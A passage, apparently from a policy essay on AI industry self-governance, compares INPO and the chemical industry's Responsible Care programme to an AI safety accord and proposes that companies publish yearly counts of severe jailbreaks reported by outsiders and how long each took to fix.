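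INPO's ranking of its members would be harder to copy. Utilities mostly did not compete for the same customers when they founded INPO, but an AI company ranked last on safeguards would fear that its rivals would tell its customers. Auditors under the Accord could more easily copy the private meeting with the chief executive by presenting their findings in person to the chief executive and to the board committee that reviews compliance.

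Researchers could test Responsible Care only because the law required members and non-members to report the same emissions. The AI companies could begin something similar with the forum's new scale for rating jailbreaks. Each year they could publish how many severe jailbreaks outsiders reported to them and how many days each took to fix. Developers outside the forum, such as Mistral and SpaceX, would need to publish the same figures for anyone to tell whether membership made a difference.
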